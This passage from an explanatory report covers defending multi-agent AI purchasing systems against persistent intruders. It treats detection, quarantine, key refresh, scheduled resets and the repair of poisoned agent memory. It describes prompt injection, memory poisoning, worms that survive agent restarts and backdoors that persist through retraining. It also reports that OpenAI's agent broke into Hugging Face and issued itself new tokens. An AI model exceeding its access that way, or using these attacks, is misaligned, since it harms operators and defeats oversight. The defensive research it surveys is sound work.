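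There is even less evidence for groups of agents. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of evidence from source to action, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues still list monitoring, containment and attribution among the open problems. The purchasing company can therefore expect provenance graphs to help it investigate a fraud, but it can't rely on them to detect one.

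### One million messages and ten attacks

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a large company's agents exchange a million messages a day, of which ten are malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch about ten malicious messages.

| | Messages | Alerts |
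|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | about 10 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,010 |

The chance that any particular alert is real is therefore

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

If each alert took five minutes to check, the company would need more than ten full-time staff, and they would find about one real attack for every hundred alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alerts that are real.

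Leong tested a detector that looked for an agent reading its memory and then sending data out. Poisoned agents do this, but so does an assistant that looks up a customer's address and emails them. Across 13 models, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. If one session in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85% of alerts would point to a real attack. A rule that looked for emails to outside recipients also raised false alarms, flagging all 129 legitimate business emails in a further test.

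### Combining alerts

The company could instead raise an alarm only when two detectors flag the same activity. If the second detector were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, the two together would catch 98% of attacks and produce about one false alarm a day, so about nine alarms in ten would be real. But an unusual day at work can set off both detectors. If 5% of the first detector's false alarms also triggered the second, there would be about 50 false alarms a day and only one alarm in six would be real. An attacker would also need to evade only one detector to avoid an alarm.

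Grouping similar alerts saves work without requiring two detectors to agree. Xiao and colleagues grouped processes that behaved alike and treated the most common behaviour as harmless. This cut NodLink's false-alarm rate from about 25% to about 10%. An analyst could also check one process per group, which reduced the work by two-thirds. But a patient attacker can repeat an action until it is common enough to pass as harmless.

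Correlating events over time is more useful against an APT. A change to a supplier's bank details is a weak signal, and so is a large payment, but a large payment that depends on a recent, unconfirmed change is a much stronger one. The provenance graph connects the two events even if they are weeks apart. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* describes monitoring agents that remember earlier events and fetch more logs when something looks suspicious. But a monitoring agent has to read what the attacker wrote, so it is also exposed to prompt injection and should not be able to edit the logs or release an agent from quarantine.

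The base rate of attacks also rises if the company monitors fewer, more important events. If it changes only three suppliers' bank details a month, an employee can check every change. The company could also put a fake contract where no agent has any reason to look, and treat any attempt to open it as an alarm. This can occasionally cause a false alarm, since one group of agents in Triedman and colleagues' tests explored a folder that nobody had asked it to.

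### Ways to cut off an intruder

Once the company suspects an agent, it can respond in several ways.

| Response | What it stops | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | One agent's messages, tools and memory writes | The other agents, without that agent's help |
| Revoked connection | One route, such as the web researcher's messages to the manager agent | The agent's other work |
| Circuit breaker | One kind of action after it passes a limit, such as payments to recently changed accounts | Everything below the limit |
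| Shutdown | All the agents | Whatever employees can do by hand |

Quarantine should cut the agent off without destroying evidence. Some malware exists only in a machine's working memory, so the company should copy that memory before switching anything off. It also has to freeze what the agent has already written, such as the false bank details. A forward search from the price list shows which records to freeze until the company can restore a clean state.

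A circuit breaker acts automatically, which matters because attackers can move faster than an employee can respond to an alert. Criminal groups often specialise, with one breaking in and handing access to another that carries out the theft or extortion. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The breaker needs to be in software the agents can't change, such as the payment program or the gateway between zones, not in an agent's prompt.

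Acting quickly can also alert a spy. If the company quarantines one agent, an attacker who controls two will know that somebody has noticed and may hide the second. When no confidential data is leaving and no payment is imminent, it can make sense to watch for a few hours and then cut off everything the attacker controls at once. Money or contracts may still leave while the company waits, so the payment program should keep blocking suspicious payments.

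### Attackers who set off the alarm on purpose

If the company's software quarantines the mail reader after three suspected injections in an hour, anyone with an email account could send three obvious injections and stop the company from reading its orders. An extortionist could do this every morning, and a thief might do it once so that employees hurry through the backlog and pay less attention to a forged invoice in it.

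The company can reduce this risk by keeping the response as narrow as possible. It could block the sender instead of the mail reader, and hold payments to new accounts while still paying suppliers whose details haven't changed. A full shutdown stops much more work, so a person should usually decide whether to order one, and employees need to practise running purchasing by hand.

Quarantine can also give an attacker a majority in a vote. If an attacker controls two of five checkers, the three honest ones can outvote them, but if the attacker plants evidence that gets two honest checkers quarantined, the attacker will control two of the remaining three. The company should replace a quarantined checker before the next vote or keep requiring three votes for approval, although the second option may stop all payments.

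An attacker can also learn what the company is watching from how it responds. They could send 20 price lists, each with a different suspicious feature, and see which ones get no reply. They could find a circuit breaker's limit by repeatedly halving the range it might fall in. The company can remove the easiest clue by sending the same acknowledgement whether or not it blocks a message. It can also delay visible responses or vary the limit slightly, but an insider agent may still notice when its requests begin to fail.

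### From the agent to the person

Signatures and logs can connect the payment to the payments agent's key, and the graph can connect it to the mail reader's note and the forged email. This is enough to decide what to quarantine, but it doesn't identify the thief, and each further step depends on weaker evidence. The email may have come from a supplier's hijacked account, through a server that somebody rented under a false name. The bank account may belong to someone who was paid to lend it.

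Even inside the company, a key doesn't prove who used it. If the log contains an approval from the finance director's account, the director may have approved the payment, clicked without reading, or had the password stolen. Zhao and colleagues make this point with an invented case in which the records establish that a confirmation came through a user's account, but not what the user understood or intended, or who is legally responsible.

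Specialisation among criminals adds another difficulty, because the group that broke in may not be the one that stole anything. A state can also leave misleading clues, such as messages in another country's language. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, there was no outside attacker to find. Investigators could trace those actions to a company and its agents, but that doesn't settle how much the people who designed the test are to blame.

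When an incident involves agents from two companies, each company can blame the other. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the agent receiving a task should record a link to the entry in the requesting agent's log, along with a signed statement of what it was allowed to do. The purchasing company could then prove that the supplier's agent had asked for a change of bank details. To find out who controlled that agent at the time, the purchasing company would still need the supplier's logs, and probably help from banks, email providers and the police.

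## Removing an intruder and limiting its return

On day 60 of the steel fraud, the real supplier complains that nobody has paid it. The purchasing company traces the payment back to the forged price list and deletes the false bank details. But the attacker may also have copied a key, planted a second note or taken over another agent, and someone investigating only the missing payment could miss all of these. The company therefore has to rebuild whatever the attacker might have touched. It can also renew its machines and keys on a schedule, so that an undetected intruder loses access too.

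### An attacker who moves around

The 3f + 1 rule for voting servers assumes that the set of faulty servers is fixed. In 1991, Ostrovsky and Yung's *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* described an attacker that moves between machines, now known as a mobile adversary. Their model divides time into rounds. In each round, the attacker infects some machines while the defenders find and clean infected ones at the same rate. The attacker can control only a limited fraction of the machines in any one round, but over many rounds it may control every machine at some point.

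Suppose the company keeps its supplier register on four servers, a setup that can tolerate one dishonest server. An attacker takes over the first server in January, the company rebuilds it in February, and the attacker takes over the second in March. If the company counts every server the attacker has ever controlled, two of the four are bad and the guarantee no longer applies. The mobile adversary model counts only the servers an attacker controls at the same time, so under that model the guarantee still holds. This model fits an APT better, since an attacker who keeps returning for years may get into most of the machines at some point.

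An attacker can still use secrets copied from the first server after the company rebuilds it. For example, an attacker who copied a complete signing key in January can still use it in March. The company therefore has to replace its secrets as well as rebuild its machines.

### Key shares that expire

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), by Amir Herzberg and three colleagues, showed how to do this. Suppose three agents on separate machines share the key that signs the company's payments, and any two of them can sign. The key is the value of a straight line at x = 0, and each agent holds a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points are enough to determine the line, and therefore the key, but one point is consistent with every possible key.

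This example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. The key is 7, the value of the line 7 + 3x at x = 0, and the three agents hold the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3. To refresh the shares, each agent adds the value of a second line, 5x, at its own x. This leaves the key unchanged because 5x is zero at x = 0.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
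| Old shares, from 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Refresh, from 5x | 5 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| New shares, from 7 + 8x | 4 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Anyone with the shares of agents 1 and 2 can compute the key by doubling agent 1's share and subtracting agent 2's. The old shares give 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11, and the new ones give 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. But an attacker who stole agent 1's share before the refresh and agent 2's share after it gets 2 × 10 − 1 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11 and the wrong key. The attacker can't correct the error without knowing which line the agents added, so every key from 0 to 10 is still equally likely.

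No single agent should choose the refresh line, because an attacker who controlled that agent could update stolen shares. Each agent picks its own random line through zero and sends each of the others its value on that line. If the agents pick 2x, 4x and 10x, the refresh line is their sum, 16x, which is 5x modulo 11. The protocol must also check that every line passes through zero, because a hijacked agent could otherwise change the key and stop all payments.

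The agents can sign without ever putting the key together. In a common type of signature, the signer computes r + ck, where k is the key, r is a random number used once, and c depends on the message. Since k = 2s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the first two shares, agents 1 and 2 can divide the work:

r + ck = (r₁ + 2cs₁) + (r₂ − cs₂)

Each agent computes one bracket from its own share and its part of r. Real protocols use far larger numbers and add steps to guard against dishonest signers. The bank sees an ordinary signature and keeps using the same public key, so the company can refresh the shares every night without telling the bank.

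The agents have to erase their old shares, including any in backups. An attacker who controls an agent during a refresh learns both its old and its new share, so that agent counts as compromised in both periods. If the attacker gets two shares from the same period, they have the key permanently, and the company has to replace it. An attacker who can deceive two agents into signing a false payment doesn't need any shares, so each agent should check the order separately.

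### Recovering a private channel

The agents also have keys for encrypting their messages to one another. An attacker who copied the web researcher's keys could read its messages from another computer, even after the company rebuilt the agent's machine. Katriel Cohn-Gordon, Cas Cremers and Luke Garratt showed in *On Post-compromise Security* (2016) that it is possible, under some conditions, to communicate privately with someone whose secrets an attacker already has, and gave the first formal definitions of this property.

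The two agents can recover from stolen keys by running a new Diffie–Hellman exchange and mixing the result into their next key, which shuts out an attacker who only listens. But an attacker who has the web researcher's identity key and can intercept its traffic could pose as the web researcher during the exchange and stay in the conversation. Recovery therefore depends on at least one exchange that the attacker doesn't interfere with. *How fast do you heal?*, by Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, compares protocols by how many messages an attacker can exploit before the channel is private again.

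Messaging Layer Security (MLS), which the IETF published in 2023, extends this to groups. It arranges the members as the leaves of a tree. Each junction above them has a key that only the members below it know, and the members derive the group's message key from the key at the top. To update, a member replaces its own key and every key on its path to the top, then encrypts the new keys for the rest of the group. In a balanced tree of 1,000 members, that path has about ten junctions, so an update takes much less work than contacting everyone separately.

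Whether an update shuts out an intruder who has copied the web researcher's keys depends on who makes it and when.

| Event | Can the intruder read later messages? |
|---|---|
| The web researcher updates after the company has rebuilt its machine | No |
| The web researcher updates while the intruder still controls its machine | Yes, because the intruder can read the new keys there |
| Only the manager agent updates | Yes, because the manager agent encrypts the new keys with old ones that the intruder has |
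| The manager agent removes the web researcher from the group | No, unless the intruder also has another member's keys |

The web researcher also needs a new signing key and certificate, or the intruder could still sign messages in its name. If the web researcher belongs to several groups, it has to recover in each of them. *Efficient Post-Compromise Security Beyond One Group* (Cremers, Hale and Kohbrok, 2019) addresses this problem. These steps do not remove the false bank details from the agents' memory.

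### Servers renewed on a schedule

Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000), applied scheduled renewal to replicas, the servers that keep identical copies of a record and vote on changes. A timer on each replica periodically restarts it from code that an intruder cannot change. The replica then replaces its keys, compares its records with those of the other replicas, and fetches correct copies of anything that differs. According to the related patent, *Byzantine fault tolerance*, nobody has to detect a failure or attack first.

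The system can survive any number of compromises over its lifetime if fewer than a third of its replicas are faulty within any one window of vulnerability. This window is the time available to an attacker to compromise enough replicas before the system renews them.

Suppose each of the company's four register servers has an independent 2% chance of being compromised each month. The table shows the chance that, at some point in three years, an attacker controls at least two of them at once.

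| How often the company rebuilds all four servers | Chance of losing the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Never | 71% |
| Every month | 8% |
| Every week | 2% |

These figures assume that each rebuild removes the intruder and that the servers share no flaw. An attacker can also lengthen the window by flooding the network, which slows renewals.

Replicas usually restart one at a time to keep the service running. If an attacker controls one of four replicas while another is restarting, only two uncompromised replicas can respond, and the service may have to pause. The compromised replica can also attack the clean one as soon as it returns. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes laboratory tests of a worm that used a language model to plan a separate attack on each machine. In a deliberately vulnerable network of 33 machines, it copied itself to about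 20 on average over seven days. Cleaning infected machines one by one would achieve little while the others could reinfect them, so after a known intrusion the company should disconnect all the affected agents before it rebuilds any of them.

### How often should the company reset?

Frequent resets take time and interrupt work, but they also force an attacker to spend effort regaining access. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this contest as a game between two players over one resource, such as a server or a key. Either player can take control at any moment, but each move carries a fixed penalty. Neither can see who has control before moving.

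Suppose the company resets a server every D days and the attacker attacks it every A days, with both schedules starting at random times. Each attack costs the attacker the value of ten days of control.

If the attacker attacks no more often than the company resets, each attack falls at a random point between two resets. The attacker then keeps control for an average of D/2 days, so the average profit from an attack, in days of control, is

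D/2 − 10

This is positive only if D is greater than 20. With resets every 30 days, each attack gains 15 days of control and costs the attacker as much as ten days are worth. Resetting every 14 days cuts the gain to seven days, so the attacker loses money.

Attacking more often doesn't help. After each reset, the attacker waits A/2 days on average to regain control and then keeps it for the remaining D − A/2 days. This takes D/A attacks, some of which hit a server that the attacker already controls. The average gain per attack is therefore

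(D − A/2) ÷ (D/A) = A − A²/(2D)

which falls short of D/2 by (D − A)²/(2D), a number that is never negative. So if the company resets the server more often than every 20 days, the attacker can't make a profit at any regular pace.

The most important assumption is that a reset removes the intruder. If the company restarts the mail reader but reloads the same poisoned memory, the attacker can return without further effort, and more frequent resets only use more of the company's resources.

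Re-entry may also become easier. An attacker who has already studied the company and built an exploit might need only one day of control, instead of ten, to make another break-in worth the effort. The company would then need to reset at least every two days. It can make re-entry harder by fixing the flaw the attacker used, changing the stolen credentials and checking whether the old route still works.

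The 20-day limit also depends on the attacker not knowing when resets happen. But an intruder will often notice that their connection has stopped. Someone who attacks immediately after each reset keeps control for all D days, so the limit drops from 20 days to ten. *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, describes a variant in which the defender's resets are visible but attacks take time to succeed. The company would then keep control while each attack was under way.

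The value of controlling a server does not always grow steadily over time. If an attack costs €10,000 and each day inside the server is worth €1,000, the attacker needs ten days to break even, but one stolen payment of €60,000 would cover six attacks. An attacker could also copy the contracts in an hour and then have no reason to stay. Resets are most useful against an attacker who wants a steady supply of new information. Even then, a state may keep paying for access that a criminal would consider too expensive.

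### Rebuilding the agents

Restarting an agent is not enough to remove an intruder. The worm that Zhang and colleagues tested on OpenClaw survived five restarts in all 90 persistence trials, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. Some infected agents also looked healthy. A filter could block the worm's harmful command while the agent still stored the worm and passed it on, so the absence of harmful actions isn't evidence that an agent is clean.

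The company should rebuild each agent from a software image that none of the agents could have changed, with approved versions of its instructions, tools and skills. It should do this before issuing new credentials, or an intruder still on the old machine could read them.

Defenders also need to cancel any credentials that the intruder created. During the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agent issued itself new tokens that could write to some of Hugging Face's code. A defender who changed only the original password might have left such tokens working. The purchasing company therefore has to list every account, token and forwarding rule that the affected agents could have created, and cancel any that it cannot explain.

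### Choosing a point to return to

The software image has an approved version, but the agents' memory changes every day. The simplest way to repair poisoned memory is to restore a saved copy, or checkpoint, from before the poisoning. In the steel fraud, restoring a checkpoint from before day 1 would lose two months of legitimate notes, but one from day 30 would still contain the false bank details.

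An investigator can date the poisoning by finding its entry point. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) does this by combining agents' logs with analysis of their source code. If the logs are missing but the company has 60 daily checkpoints, it can check the middle one for the false record and keep halving the range, which will find the first checkpoint containing the record in about six checks. But this dates only the record the company already knows about, and the attacker may have planted another one earlier.

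Old checkpoints may no longer exist. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps at most 20 per project by default and can create a new one whenever it is about to change a file, so one busy day could replace all the older ones. Since some intruders stay for more than a year, the company needs to keep at least a few checkpoints for longer than that, in storage that the agents cannot change. It also has to decide whether a checkpoint is safe to use. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates this decision from the restoring itself, because software that always restores the latest checkpoint may restore a poisoned one.

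Even a faithful rollback can make an agent repeat an action it has already taken. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an invoice-payment agent built on the LangGraph framework. A user approved one payment, and the framework saved a checkpoint. The agent paid, then asked an outside service for the receipt. The attacker controlled that service and could make the request fail before the framework had recorded the payment. The agent then returned to the checkpoint, where it had approval but no record of paying, and paid again.

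In a second attack, a coding agent removed malware from some software and scanned the clean version. A rollback restored the infected files but left the successful scan result in the agent's history, so the agent released the infected software as safe. The attacker did not alter a checkpoint in either case. Wu and colleagues also examined 1,735 task runs on five systems and report that recovery failures were common, though the type of failure varied with what each system saved.

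The purchasing company should never roll back its records of completed payments, used capabilities and cancelled tokens. If the payment program returned to its state on day 30, it might accept a capability an agent had already used on day 35, or a token the company had cancelled on day 40. Before the agents resume work, someone should compare their restored state with the bank's statement and repeat any approvals or security checks that depended on newer data.

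### Removing only the poisoned memories

The company could instead keep the current memory and delete only the false entries, which works well once somebody has identified them. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the poisoned entry and repeating the search turned more than 90% of poisoned answers into clean ones at the three difficulty levels tested.

Agents are much less reliable when they have to find the poisoned memory entry themselves. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In one example, a supplier's document gives payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the instructions without the date and later sends money to an old account. In the repair test, the agents received a general request to clean up their memory, which didn't identify the malicious entry.

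The agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but kept all the legitimate memories they needed in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. The choice of agent software made a large difference. OpenClaw repaired 93.3% of its cases and Hermes only 24.0%, although both used the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same memory system, A-MEM. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, so small differences could be due to chance, but the gap between OpenClaw and Hermes is too large to dismiss that way.

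Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven automatic repair procedures on a store with 30 poisoned entries. He scored them with

harmonic mean(E, U) × R

where E measures how much poison the procedure removes, U how much useful memory it keeps, and R how well it prevents the poison from returning. A procedure that does nothing scores zero, and so does one that deletes everything. Deleting entries from untrusted sources did best, with 0.64. Software that searched the text for signs of an attack scored only 0.036, probably because most of the entries were plausible false statements.

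Munirathinam designed both the memory system and the benchmark, so somebody else should repeat the test. The result makes sense, though, because the false bank details look like any other bank details and only their source distinguishes them. No automatic procedure removed poison embedded in an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source without also destroying useful memory. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

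*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories while reinforcing useful ones. This might suit an agent's general preferences, but the company should block the thief's account number immediately, because it could still pay the thief while the memory weakens.

Marking an entry as invalid may not stop agents from using it either. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old rule, such as one letting a single employee transfer up to $1 million, and the rule that replaced it. None of the systems enforced the change in every case. Some never recorded that the old rule was invalid, while others recorded it but did not expose this to the application or ignored it when searching. Two systems, in at least one of their configurations, returned both rules and ranked the old one first. Agents then chose the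 unsafe action in more than two out of five trials. A check that withholds invalid entries from the model prevented this where the memory system identified which entries were invalid or the two rules visibly contradicted each other.

The company also has to look for copies. If the manager agent summarised the supplier's record on day 20, deleting the original leaves the false account number in the summary. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends listing everything derived from the unsafe entry and testing whether any of it can bring the problem back.

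There is still little evidence on how well complete recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, counts 27 that deal with recovery. None reports how often recovery succeeds, how much data it loses and what resources it takes. Newer memory tests measure part of this, but they don't cover a group of agents that has to recover its machines, keys and memories together.

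### How a clean system becomes infected again

Even a correct rebuild can fail if the company reconnects the new agents to something that the attacker still controls or has already altered.

| What the company keeps | How the attack returns | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| The forged price list in its mail archive | The mail reader searches the archive and records the false account again | Quarantine the document and every copy of it |
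| A backdoored model | The new runtime loads the same model, which still responds to its trigger | Replace the model with one from a different, verified source |
| A tampered software package | The coding agent installs it again from the approved list | Remove it from the list and check earlier versions |
| A connection to a supplier whose email account the attacker controls | The supplier's real address sends another false notice | Suspend the connection until the supplier has recovered too |

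Further training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor from a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reviews an experiment in which safety training, including training on attacks, did not reliably remove a hidden behaviour. In another experiment, attacks on backdoored agents generally still succeeded more than 90% of the time after further training on clean data. Researchers planted the backdoors in both experiments, so the results don't show how common backdoors are in real models. If the hidden instruction is only in the memory, rebuilding the memory removes it and the company can keep the model.

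Zha and Wang propose rules that would make reinfection harder. The runtime records which files contain outside text and doesn't load them into a context where the agent can take high-risk actions. Configuration files stay sealed, and free-form summaries cannot enter trusted memory. An agent that has to read outside text temporarily loses its more dangerous tools. Zha and Wang prove that these rules together prevent a worm from spreading through stored files, and report that the rules stopped every attack in their own tests. The proof assumes that the runtime tracks outside text correctly, so it wouldn't hold against an attacker on the host who can change the runtime.

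Before reconnecting the rebuilt agents to the bank, the purchasing company can run them on copies of its retained emails and documents with a simulated payment service. If the false account number reappears in a payment order, the company has missed a source of it. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the intruder is gone, because a backdoor may activate only on a phrase that appears in none of those documents.
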